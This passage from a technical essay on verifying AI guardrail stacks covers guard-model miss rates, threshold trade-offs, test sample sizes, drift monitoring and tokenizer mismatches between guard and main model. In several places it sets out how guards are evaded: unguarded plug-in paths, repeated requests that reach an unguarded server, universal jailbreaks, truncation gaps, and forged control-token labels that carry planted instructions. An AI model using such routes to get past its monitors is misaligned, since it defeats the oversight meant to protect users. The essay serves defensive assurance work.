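These are judgements about a system nobody had built. They assume that applications protect themselves from the services they use, for instance by encrypting their files, and Biggs and colleagues concede that most existing applications don't. Heiser is one of the creators of seL4, so the judges had a stake in the result. Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. Even so, an error of twice that size would not overturn the finding that most of the flaws would have done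 less damage.

The study supports shrinking the trusted base, even if the total amount of code stays the same. The imagined system has all the functions of Linux and may have as many lines, but a bug in most of those lines can no longer compromise everything else. A small kernel is not necessarily safe, though. Heiser notes that the commercial microkernels QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx have all had critical vulnerabilities.

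### From parts to a chance of failure

None of these counts is a probability. To get one, take a sufficient base T with n parts. The claim holds whenever every part works, so it can fail only if at least one part fails. Let F₁ be the event that part 1 fails during a given month, F₂ the event that part 2 does, and so on. Then:

P(claim fails) ≤ P(F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₙ)

The first step holds because some failures do no harm. The second holds because the sum counts a month twice if two parts fail in it. Suppose that over 1,000 months the program that starts the sandbox fails in 20 and the operating system fails in 30. At most 50 months contain a failure, and fewer if both ever fail in the same month.

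The sum bound does not assume that parts fail independently, so it suits guardrail stacks, whose parts often share machines, administrators and a release pipeline. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* does assume independence when it gives the accuracy of a chain of n agents, each right 94.3% of the time, as 0.943ⁿ. For ten agents, that formula implies a 44% chance of at least one error, while the sum bound gives 57%. If all ten always erred on the same inputs, the chance would be only 5.7%. With 18 agents, the sum exceeds 100% and the bound is uninformative. For rare failures, however, the two methods nearly agree. Ten independent parts that each fail 0.1% of the time have a combined failure chance just under the bound of 1%.

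Removing a part from the base removes a term from the sum, which is the basic argument for a small base. But the terms can differ greatly in size. A guard model with a 5% chance of error contributes more than 49 other parts combined if each fails 0.1% of the time, and deleting a dozen of those parts would lower the total by only 1.2 percentage points. If the firm forgets to count a part, the sum omits that part's failures, so the calculated bound may be too low.

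### Working out the loss for claim A

For claim A, it is simpler to apply the bound to one forbidden request picked at random from the month's 1,000. If the guard model misses 5% of the forbidden requests it sees, those misses alone amount to 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 requests a month.

Now suppose a faulty setting also lets 10% of the traffic bypass the guard for 3 of the month's 30 days. If forbidden requests arrive evenly, the share that bypasses the guard is 0.10 × 3/30 = 0.01, or 10 requests. The sum bound gives an expected loss of at most 60. The exact figure is 59.5, because the guard would have missed an average of 0.5 of those 10 requests anyway.

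Claim A allows at most 50. A guard model that just meets the promised 95% therefore leaves no room for any other failure, and even a short, partial outage can push the expected result past the limit. The guard model's own miss rate would have to be about 4% to keep the result within the limit despite this outage.

The claim covers "any month", but 50 is only the monthly average. Even without an outage, a guard with a 5% miss rate would let through more than 50 requests in a little under half of all months, if the misses are independent. The firm needs to either lower the guard's miss rate or weaken its claim.

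### When the attacker chooses the path

All of this assumes that forbidden requests are spread across the traffic like any others. Suppose the unguarded 10% is everything that comes through a new plug-in for the programmers' text editor. A programmer who wants to get forbidden requests through and notices that the plug-in never refuses anything will send them all that way, so the guard will stop none of them during those three days.

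In general, let wᵢ be the share of forbidden requests that take path i, and mᵢ the fraction of those that get through. The two kinds of loss are then:

average loss = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

attacker's loss = the largest mᵢ among the paths the attacker can reach

If 99% of requests take a path that misses 5% of attacks and 1% take a plug-in path that misses all of them, the average loss is 5.95%, but an attacker who always uses the plug-in path succeeds every time. Fixing the plug-in would lower the average by only about one percentage point, so a firm that ranked its repairs by average loss might postpone that fix.

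Hiding the gap doesn't solve the problem, because repeated requests can still reach it. Suppose the firm assigns each request at random to one of ten servers, and one of them lacks the guard. A programmer who sends the same request 22 times has about a 90% chance of reaching the unguarded server at least once, even if the guard on the other nine is perfect.

A guard model's misses can cluster in the same way. In a May 2025 description of its safeguards, Anthropic said the most concerning evasion techniques are "universal" ones, which get accurate answers to most questions in a forbidden domain. A guard with a 5% average miss rate could still miss nearly every request that uses such a technique, as long as few people use it. In the same document, Anthropic said it lets some users have models whose output these classifiers don't restrict, which is another kind of unguarded path. Such exemptions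 add little to the average loss, but an attacker who takes over an exempt account bypasses the classifiers completely.

Any report of a miss rate must therefore state who was sending the requests. Anthropic's action classifier for Claude Code missed 7% of a set of attacks designed to find its weaknesses, and the company warned against reading this as the miss rate on real traffic. Applying a rate measured on ordinary traffic to a determined attacker is a more dangerous mistake.

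The missing bioweapon classifiers show how much the two kinds of loss can differ. According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain*, Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan the retained conversations. Reviewers then examined 62 high-risk conversations that did not come from Anthropic's attack exercises and found no misuse that gave attackers practical help. If the scan was reliable, the actual loss was close to zero. But that result depended on what some 50,000 people happened to ask. Any of them who had discovered the gap could have used it for up to 11 months, with only the model's refusals to stop them.

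Averages still work for claim A if it covers only ordinary traffic, but the firm should separately limit how long any path may run without the guard, however little traffic that path carries.

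## Testing the guard model's own judgement

Under Claim A, the firm's guard model may miss at most 5% of forbidden requests, but the calculations so far have used an assumed miss rate. Measuring the rate means testing four things together: the weights, the training data that shaped them, the policy text given to the model, and the score threshold for refusal. They count as one trusted component because changing any of them changes verdicts, so a test result holds only for the combination tested.

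### Training data, policy text and unusable verdicts

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a guard with a fault that came from its training data. The guard reads the main model's answer as it appears and should stop the answer once it turns harmful. Of the 144,721 harmful answers in the first training set, about 98% were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well by judging the question and ignoring the answer. When the developers tested it on pairs that combined one question with a safe and a harmful answer, it handled only 13.9% of pairs correctly. A buyer could hardly have guessed this fault from the guard's F1 of 72.8, a score that combines misses and false alarms, with 100 as perfect. The developers trained the guard further on 106,043 answers built around these failures, then averaged the old and new weights, and its F1 rose to 83.6.

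Policy text can matter more than the choice of model. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what three coding agents tried to do on 128 operations tasks and what each product's automated checker decided. The requests often omitted limits. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old test files without adding "only mine". Of the 143 actions that went beyond what the benchmark's answer key allowed, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output. When the researchers added a statement of the limits and resubmitted the same actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, depending on the product, and false alarms also fell.

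Stronger models didn't help in the same way. With a stronger model, Codex's checker missed 82 of 84 instead of 77, and Qwen Code's missed 26 of 35 instead of 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to do the second stage of the check, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On 224 permitted actions from another benchmark, false alarms rose from 23 to 134. Yang and colleagues took their added statements from the answer key, so a policy that a firm writes for itself would probably help less.

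A guard can also block an action without having judged it. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3.5-9B review 80 permitted and 80 forbidden actions and report its findings in a fixed format. No forbidden action went ahead, but in 58 cases that was because the surrounding program couldn't use the model's reply. Only 10 of the permitted actions went ahead. When the researchers forced the replies into the right format, 71 permitted actions went ahead, and the model still stopped every forbidden one.

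Unusable replies can also let unsafe content through. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) limited three reasoning models to 16 output tokens. None returned a valid score in 100 attempts, and the surrounding code filled in a default. If that default is "safe", the guard approves everything. An assessor should therefore count unusable verdicts separately from false positives and false negatives.

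### Moving the threshold

Llama Guard's first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe", and *TWGuard* (2026) uses the model's probability for that token to derive a score between 0 and 1. The firm can do the same and block every request that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more forbidden requests and blocks more permitted ones. With invented error rates, the month's 1,000 forbidden and 99,000 permitted requests might come out like this:

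| Threshold | Miss rate | Forbidden requests missed | False-alarm rate | Permitted requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 20 | 8% | 7,920 |
| 0.4 | 4% | 40 | 3% | 2,970 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 50 | 2% | 1,980 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 150 | 0.4% | 396 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 stops ten more forbidden requests a month, enough for the firm to tolerate the short outage it couldn't tolerate before. It also blocks 990 more permitted requests. Since permitted requests are 99 times as common, even a low false-alarm rate produces many wrong refusals. At 0.5, only about a third of the blocked requests (950 of 2,930) are forbidden. Jing and colleagues warn that people who are repeatedly refused by mistake may disable the guard, which would let forbidden requests through.

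Claude Code's auto mode uses a second stage that reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the fast first stage, which errs towards blocking, missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags. Together they blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. *ConformalGuard* (2026) reports a smaller loss in detection for a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4. Cutting false alarms from 4.0% to 0.8% lowered its recall, the share of bad items it catches, by 6.3 percentage points.

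Some guards produce scores that leave almost no room to adjust the decision threshold. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons before it answers were at 0 or 1. The guard kept only about a tenth of its recall when held to a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A guard's score also shouldn't be read as a probability. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that guards' confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 12.7 percentage points for Llama Guard 4 and 13.8 to 16.6 for the Qwen3Guard family. A threshold of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean that 95% of blocked requests are forbidden, and the firm has to choose its threshold by testing several on its own labelled requests.

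### Error rates of guards that read text

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers have had unusually heavy testing. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed, and uses them to block help with weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that about 16% of prompts sampled from attackers' attempts succeeded against a model without safety training. The success rate fell to 2% with a classifier on the input and to 0.5% with another on the output.

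*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which starts with a probe, a calculation on the main model's internal activations that takes very little compute. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers then spent roughly 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one technique that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

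The figure of one in 198,000 compares the number of techniques found with the number of attempts made while looking for one, so it is not a miss rate. The best probe on its own let about 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges succeed, which is closer to a miss rate. The firm couldn't use this design for claim A as worded, because a probe of this kind gives a reading only after the request has reached the main model.

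Open-weight guards, which anyone can download, have much less consistent results. *Exstill* (2026), from developers who also train guards, drew 72,229 test items from 21 public benchmarks in six languages. Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of harmless items, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which also presents a rival system, Llama Guard 4 flagged only 0.1% of a different harmless set, but stopped just 54% of attacks collected from real use. Its false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on which harmless texts are chosen, and it appears to keep that rate low by letting many attacks through.

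This kind of trade does not show up in accuracy figures. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested various models on about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, half of them harmful. Two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-5.4-mini, were both right about 86% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B missed 8.7% of harmful items and flagged 18.6% of harmless ones, while gpt-5.4-mini missed 19.4% and flagged 9.7%. The firm would want Qwen2.5-32B for claim A, if its programmers could tolerate the extra false alarms.

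F1 has the same weakness, because nobody can work out from it how many of the firm's 1,000 forbidden requests would get through. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on 1,993 prompts and on 5,000 sets of a prompt, a model's reasoning and its answer. On prompts, F1 ranged from 39.9 for the first Llama Guard to 91.2 for the larger PolyGuard, with Llama Guard 4 at 66.5 and the largest Qwen3Guard at 88.4. These scores are useful for drawing up a shortlist. Fourteen of the 18 guards did best on prompts, so a score on prompts probably overstates how well a guard will do when it reads something else.

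Some apparent misses are labelling errors in the test. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed 1,420 of its guard's failures and judged that 77% of the misses were harmless items mislabelled as harmful, while 3% of the false alarms were mislabelled. If the 77% figure held generally, a measured miss rate of 10% would really be about 2.5%. However, the guard's own developers did the review, and each miss they relabelled improved its score. The firm should have someone other than the guard's developers settle disputed labels.

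### Error rates of guards that judge actions

Evaluations of Claude Code's auto mode show how much a miss rate can vary with the test. Anthropic measured false alarms on its employees' real tool calls. It measured misses on real actions that had gone further than the user wanted and on synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data. In a later study, Anthropic swapped one dangerous command into the approval prompts of each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks with deliberately unclear limits, and Yang and colleagues reused those tasks to test a newer version.

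| Test of auto mode | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, synthetic data theft | 5.7% of 1,000 | not measured on this set |
| Anthropic, paid testers' prompts | 11% of 1,053 | not measured on this set |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier judged | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to the workload and see no contradiction. The sample sizes also matter, because 17% of 52 is about nine actions, which is compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues' miss rate rises to 81% when it includes actions that never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets edits inside the project folder through unchecked. A better model wouldn't remove these extra misses, which come from gaps in coverage.

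A firm whose programmers give vague instructions should probably expect a miss rate above 17%. The other products in Yang and colleagues' test did even worse. Codex's checker missed 78 of 84 actions, and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35.

Jing and colleagues' comparison shows that a guard can fail at a task it wasn't built for. Qwen3Guard, which is built to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, since the wording of an unauthorized refund isn't harmful. gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a policy supplied by its user, judged all 160 actions correctly. On a second set, built from the rules of real access-control software, gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly denied 174 of 767 permitted requests.

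### How many tests a claim needs

A perfect score on 80 forbidden actions sounds conclusive, but it isn't. If a guard's true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the largest p for which that chance is still at least 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p, p ≤ about 3/n

Eighty clean tests are thus consistent with a miss rate of almost 4%. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the firm would need to test about 3,000 forbidden requests without a miss. The same rule applies to false alarms. The agent guard in *Parallax* (2026) blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default configuration, which shows only that its false-alarm rate was below about 6%.

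For claim A's limit of 5%, 59 tests without a miss would be enough, but a guard with a true miss rate of 4% is unlikely to pass all 59. Each miss raises the upper bound on the miss rate, to about 4.7/n after one miss in n tests and about 6.3/n after two. If the observed miss rate were 4%, the firm would need around 1,300 forbidden requests to bring the upper bound down to 5%, which is more than it receives in a month.

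Finding those requests takes the most work. At a threshold of 0.5, about 97,000 requests a month pass the guard and 50 of them are misses, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 0.5 misses on average. The firm will have to write most of its test requests or collect them elsewhere, and then argue that they resemble the real ones.

The tests must also be independent. Anthropic commissioned an outside evaluation of planted instructions, with 72 scenarios run ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, this result would bound the success rate at about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to go much the same way, and if each scenario counts as one test, the bound is about 4%. The attacks also succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks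 off. The guard therefore had almost nothing left to catch, so the result is mainly evidence about the main models.

### When the inputs change or an attacker picks them

The 3/n rule assumes that future requests come from the same source as the test requests. *Parallax* gives an example of what happens when they don't. At the strictest setting, its guard blocked 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. Fourteen of those blocks came from a classifier that was trained on attack texts but applied to file writes and emails, and it assigned full confidence to its wrong verdicts.

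An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published its figure of zero, the researcher Rehberger reported an attack that worked in three of five runs against one of the tested models in auto mode, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Five runs are too few to give a precise rate, but they are enough to show that a bound of 0.4%, or of 4%, doesn't apply to attacks chosen because they work. More testing of the same kind wouldn't have fixed this, because the bound would still have averaged over the testers' attacks.

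Heavy attack testing does measure the effort needed to find a weakness. Cunningham and colleagues report how many hours their testers needed to find each serious one, which is a sensible measure, though it depends on the testers. Testers in the bounty programme for an earlier version of their system found no technique that got it to answer every target question in detail, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

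Monitoring can warn the firm that its test results may have expired. Nobody knows at the time which verdicts are wrong, so Leong's monitor watches the guard's scores instead. It keeps the latest 100 or 200 and calculates

D = the largest value of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If D exceeds a limit set on normal traffic, the monitor raises an alarm. Leong ran it 800 times, with four classifiers and five kinds of shift. It detected the change without also raising an alarm on an unshifted control stream in 86.8% of runs, and with the shorter window it took about 40 inputs on average.

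Those runs switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which is easier to detect than what the firm faces. In a simulation where only part of the traffic changed, at least 20% of it had to change for the monitor to catch the shift four times in five. A method that accumulates small deviations needed only a 4% change, and detected it after about 930 inputs. Forbidden requests make up 1% of the firm's traffic, so even if they tripled, the change would be smaller than any that Leong tested. On harmless traffic from several sources, such as code and creative writing, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, so the firm would have to calibrate it on its own mix of traffic.

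The monitor is weakest against attacks aimed at the guard itself, because a successful attack gives the request an ordinary score. It missed such attacks in 38 of 40 runs. A second guard that the attacker hasn't targeted does better. In Leong's test, Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 attacked inputs that the first classifier had passed.

An alarm shows only that the scores have changed, so the firm still has to label fresh requests to learn whether the guard has become worse. *ConformalGuard* recommends recalibrating after any change of model or prompt, even if no alarm has sounded.

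### The error that toolchain faults add to

At a threshold of 0.5, the firm's guard misses 50 forbidden requests a month when the rest of the stack works. A fault elsewhere matters for claim A in proportion to the number of misses it adds. If a numerical change in the inference engine turned one correct block in 10,000 into a pass, it would add about one miss a year, and the firm could reasonably work on something else. A fault that raised the miss rate from 5% to 6% would add ten misses a month.

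That second fault would be hard to see in the error rate. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 6% error rate from a 5% one, the firm would need about 8,000 forbidden requests from before the fault and as many from after it, or eight months of traffic on each side. If it ran the same 1,000 forbidden requests through the old and new versions, it could expect about ten more misses from the new one and could look at each changed verdict. Toolchain faults can therefore be much easier to find than the guard's own errors, if someone keeps the old version for comparison.

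Against an attacker, the baseline is the success rate of the best available technique. An attacker who already gets past the guard in three of five tries gains little from a subtle compiler fault, but has more reason to look for one if the guard is harder to get past. Claim B has no such background error because its trusted computing base contains no guard model.

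## Checking that the guard and the main model read the same text

Claim A depends on the guard model and the main model receiving the same text. The characters a programmer types reach each model through a separate chain of small programs, so the firm has to check that both chains deliver the same content.

### From characters to tokens

The serving software places each message in a chat template, a fixed pattern that labels the system's instructions, the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of tools so the model can distinguish them. The labels are control strings, and the tokenizer reserves a number for each. The main model's template surrounds a request with the firm's instructions to the agent, while the guard's surrounds the same request with the policy.

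The tokenizer then turns the filled-in template into numbers. Hugging Face's *Components*, the documentation of a widely used tokenizer library, describes most of the steps:

1. **Control strings.** The tokenizer looks for control strings and replaces each with its reserved number.
2. **Normalization.** It standardizes the remaining characters. Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, allows é as one character or as an e followed by an accent. The form called NFC uses the single character and NFD the pair. NFKC also replaces styled characters with plain ones, so x² becomes x2.
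3. **Pre-splitting.** It cuts the text at spaces, punctuation or digits, and no token may cross a cut.
4. **Subword splitting.** Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from single characters and joins the pairs that were most frequent in its training text. A common word ends up as one token and a rare word as several.
5. **Finishing.** It may add markers at the start and end, and it cuts off whatever exceeds a set maximum length.

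Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization* uses the example sentence "Hello, how are you?" with an extra space before "you". BERT is an older Google model, and models derived from it often serve as classifiers. GPT-2 is an early OpenAI text generator. In the table, ␣ stands for a space.

| | BERT (uncased) | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| After normalization | hello,␣how␣are␣␣you? | Hello,␣how␣are␣␣you? |
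| Pieces | hello / , / how / are / you / ? | Hello / , / ␣how / ␣are / ␣ / ␣you / ? |
| Spacing and capitals | Lost | Kept |

The lost space does no harm here. But in Python, indentation determines which commands belong to a loop or a condition, so a guard with BERT's tokenizer would judge code without that structure.

Models with the same brand name can have different tokenizers. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) reports that "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing" takes 18 tokens with Llama 2, 15 with Llama 3 and 16 with Llama 4.

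### Different normalization

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 tokenizers. Ten, including those of Llama-3.2 and GPT-4o, don't normalize Unicode. Two, including Qwen-3's, use NFC, one uses NFD and one uses NFKC. Two of the 14 also collapse runs of spaces and remove or replace invisible zero-width characters. If the firm paired a guard built on Llama with a main model built on Qwen, the two could receive different characters for the same "café".

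The researchers also trained 14 small models that were identical except for the tokenizer and asked them easy questions in altered spellings. When the questions used decorative Unicode letters, 13 of the models lost between 51% and 61% of their accuracy. The model whose tokenizer applied NFKC normalization, which turns those letters into plain ones, lost 11%. These models answered multiple-choice questions and weren't guards, but the result suggests that normalization alone can determine whether a model understands a text.

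Editing the guard's normalizer to match the main model's is risky. Hugging Face's *The tokenization pipeline* warns that anyone who changes a tokenizer's normalization should probably retrain the tokenizer. It is safer to normalize the text once, before the two paths separate, and send the result to both models. For a coding agent, NFC is a better choice than NFKC, which would alter some of the programmers' symbols.

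Any other clean-up should happen at the same point. *enclawed* (2026), a hardening framework for AI assistants, replaces control characters, removes zero-width characters and text-direction overrides, and marks lines that start with what looks like a speaker's label. If the firm ran this step only on the guard's copy, the guard would check the cleaned text while the main model received the original.

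### Different truncation

Most guard models have a fixed window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, according to *HaloGuard 1.0*, while main models often accept far more. Some program must therefore shorten a long request before the guard reads it, usually without giving an error message. The guard then misses the newest text if the program cuts the end, or the earlier context if it cuts the start.

Suppose 3% of the firm's 1,000 forbidden requests a month are longer than the guard's window, and in half of those the forbidden part comes after the point where the text is cut off. The guard then misses those 15 requests. At the threshold of 0.4 it also misses 4% of the other 985, for a total of about 54 a month. Claim A allows at most 50, so the claim fails even though the guard model works as it did in testing.

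A program that people don't think of as part of the guard can also cut the text. One of Leong's tests placed harmful passages inside harmless texts of 2,152 to 6,098 characters, but the program that loaded them kept only the first 1,000 characters of each. For 200 of the 300 texts, the guards scored only the harmless surrounding text. The monitor still raised alarms because that text differed from normal traffic, so the results looked like successful detection. Leong found and reported the fault.

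A guard can score well on a test even when its input is truncated. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, examined a guard that compares each text with a small set of labelled examples, partly through an encoder that reads at most 256 tokens. In one task, the guard checked an answer against a source passage, which came first in the input. The limit cut off the question and the answer in 61% to 66% of medium-length inputs and in every input over 1,000 tokens. On a test of harmful content, the same encoder still scored a random harmful long text above a random harmless one 76% to 81% of the time, because the harmful topic ran through the whole text and so appeared in the first 256 tokens.

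Two models with the same token limit can still read different amounts of text, because their tokens hold different amounts of text. Leong found that 20 tokens from DeBERTa, a small classifier, became roughly 35 in Llama Guard's tokenizer, or about 1.7 times as many. But the test used 100 random sequences of DeBERTa tokens, not sentences. Such sequences are bound to be compact for DeBERTa's tokenizer, so the ratio probably overstates the difference on real requests.

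Roberts and colleagues give a better guide for real text. Across ten tokenizers, the number of characters per token differed by about 20% to 50% on essays, code, web pages and similar material, and by 100% on emoji and long numbers. If the guard's tokenizer produces 40% more tokens than the main model's, a request that is 2,000 tokens for the main model is 2,800 for the guard. A guard with a 2,048-token limit would cut off more than a quarter of the request.

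*HaloGuard 1.0* splits long inputs into overlapping windows and flags the whole input if any window looks unsafe. With windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048, an input of 10,000 tokens needs four passes through the guard. With windows of 1,024 that advance by 512, it needs 19. Each pass can raise a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 2% per window, the sum bound puts the chance of a false alarm on the whole input at no more than 8% for four windows and 38% for 19, so the firm would need to recalibrate its threshold for long requests.

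Using a guard with a larger context window is simpler but may not work as well. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guards on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and found that their recall on unsafe content fell by more than half on average as the inputs grew. They attribute the drop to dilution, since the unsafe part was a smaller share of the longer inputs.

### The wrong chat template

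Any string is valid input to a language model, so a wrong template doesn't raise an error message. If the firm installs new guard weights but keeps the old template, the policy may end up under a label that the new model doesn't associate with instructions. The guard still returns verdicts, but the published error rates no longer apply to them. The firm can catch this by filling in the template for one sample conversation and comparing the token IDs one by one with an example from the guard's developers.

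### User text that becomes a control token

A standard tokenizer doesn't distinguish control strings added by the chat template from identical strings inside a message. If a programmer pastes a log containing the main model's label for a new speaker, the main model's tokenizer converts it to the same reserved token that marks a real change of speaker. A guard from another model family, whose tokenizer has no such token, receives the label as ordinary text.

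Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much the reserved number matters. They planted instructions behind forged labels in tool results, then compared prompts with identical text, with the labels encoded either as reserved numbers or as ordinary pieces. Using ordinary pieces lowered the attacks' success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four model families. On Qwen3-8B the difference was at most eight points, because that model could usually recognise the forged label from its text. The request, the served text and the log contain the same characters in both cases.

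The `split_special_tokens` option in Hugging Face's library encodes control strings as ordinary text, but it covers only the strings that a model's publisher has declared special. Many publishers leave out the labels for tool calls and tool results. Zhan and colleagues found this gap in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, which 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models use.

*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested 256 chat tokenizers. With the option off, all of them turned control strings in a user's message into reserved numbers. With it on, 56.6% still did, including 85% of the 59 from Qwen models. None of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI models did. Whether the option is enough therefore depends on which main model the firm runs.

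### Nameless tokenization

Yang, Jang and Lim's repair uses two encoding paths, so that only the template can produce a control token. They copy the tokenizer and empty the table that links control strings to reserved numbers. This copy encodes the messages. For the template, their program fills in a placeholder where each message will go, finds the control strings that the template itself wrote, and inserts their reserved numbers directly. The copied tokenizer encodes everything else, including the template's ordinary words. If C is the set of reserved numbers and E(t) the set of numbers that the copy produces for a text t, the design ensures that

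E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every t.

Under the new scheme, no message can contain a control token, whatever its author writes, and the model needs no retraining. In a test of 16,415 variations of control strings, the standard tokenizers produced a reserved number for 27.3%, the same tokenizers with the option on did so for 5.1%, and the new scheme did so for none.

Emptying the table isn't enough to secure the guarantee for every tokenizer. Zhan and colleagues, who built a similar encoder, point out that Kimi-K2's tokenizer keeps five tool labels in its ordinary vocabulary. Subword splitting can still assemble these labels after the table is emptied. For such tokenizers, the encoder also has to exclude the reserved entries and split the text another way.

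The repair barely changes accuracy on ordinary tasks, which averaged 88.9% over five models, against 89.1% with standard tokenization. The token sequences were identical, and the researchers attribute the gap to random variation in one model. On questions about text that contains control strings, the repair raised accuracy from 8.5% to 59.9%, whereas deleting the strings lowered it to 2.2%. This difference matters for a firm whose programmers may be debugging chat software.

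The effect on attacks was much less consistent. The table shows how often a planted instruction succeeded:

| Forged label before the instruction | Standard | Nameless |
|---|---|---|
| User turn, average of five models | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Tool result, average of two models | 33.1% | 7.4% |
| System message, average of five models | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| User turn, Llama-3.1-8B told to treat user text as data | 98.3% | 50.0% |
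| User turn, Ministral-3-8B told the same | 99.0% | 23.3% |

Most models obeyed text that merely looked like a new turn, so removing the reserved number changed little unless the system's instructions also warned against obeying such text. Forged system messages became more effective because the forged label no longer ended the user's turn, so the forged text stayed inside a message the model was already answering.

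Yang, Jang and Lim conclude that their scheme should be the default. That seems right for claim A, which concerns what reaches the main model, because after the repair a request reaches it only as text. The guard's tokenizer needs the same repair because the guard has its own control strings. But the firm shouldn't count the scheme as protection against planted instructions until it has tested its own main model.

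### Comparing the two readings

The two models usually have different vocabularies, so the firm can't compare their token numbers directly. It can capture the numbers each model received, decode them with that model's tokenizer, remove the template, and compare the two texts with each other and with the normalized request. Zhan and colleagues ran similar checks on every prompt in their experiments, confirming that the decoded prompt matched the intended string, that the untrusted part contained no reserved number where it should have none, and that everything outside that part was unchanged.

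A tokenizer fault tends to affect every text of the same kind, so the test set should cover many kinds of text. It should include accents in both encodings, indented code, emoji, long numbers, every control string of both models, and texts just below and above each length limit with a distinctive word at the start, middle and end. Testing control strings alone would miss some faults, because Zhan and colleagues describe a plausible shortcut for encoding them safely that works on those strings but drops leading spaces, discards some accents and returns nothing for emoji.

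The firm should also check that decoding the tokens and re-encoding the text returns the same tokens. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) defines the canonical tokenization of a string as the one sequence the tokenizer produces. Many other sequences decode to the same string, so "dogs" may be one token or "dog" followed by "s". If re-encoding gives different tokens, some program has probably split the text in an unusual place or used another version of the tokenizer. This can affect safety because, as *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) notes, refusals that a model learned on the usual tokens may not carry over to others.

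This round trip doesn't detect forged control tokens. A standard tokenizer encodes the forged string as a reserved number, decodes that number to the same string and encodes the string to the same number, so the test passes. With nameless tokenization, the test fails if someone re-encodes the whole prompt with the standard tokenizer, which puts the forged token back. The same error can occur in a working stack if one program passes the prompt as text and the next tokenizes it again. The repaired stack therefore has to pass token numbers to the inference engine.

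For live traffic, the firm should log the token IDs that the guard received, the input length before and after any truncation, and the tokenizer and template versions. A log of the text alone would not show truncation inside the tokenizer or a forged control token. At an average of 2,000 tokens per request and four bytes per token, the IDs for 100,000 requests a month take up about 800 megabytes. The stack can use the recorded lengths to identify any request that the guard received only in part and hold it until the guard has read the rest.

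## Checking the source-code compilers and the proofs

A reviewer of the firm's action gate reads its source code, but the server runs machine instructions that a compiler produced from it. If the compiler drops a single comparison, a correctly written gate can allow every action. Tampering or an ordinary bug can cause this, and the two call for different checks.

### Why reading the source is not enough

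Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how someone can tamper with a compiler and leave no trace in any source code. His lecture builds up to the attack in three stages:

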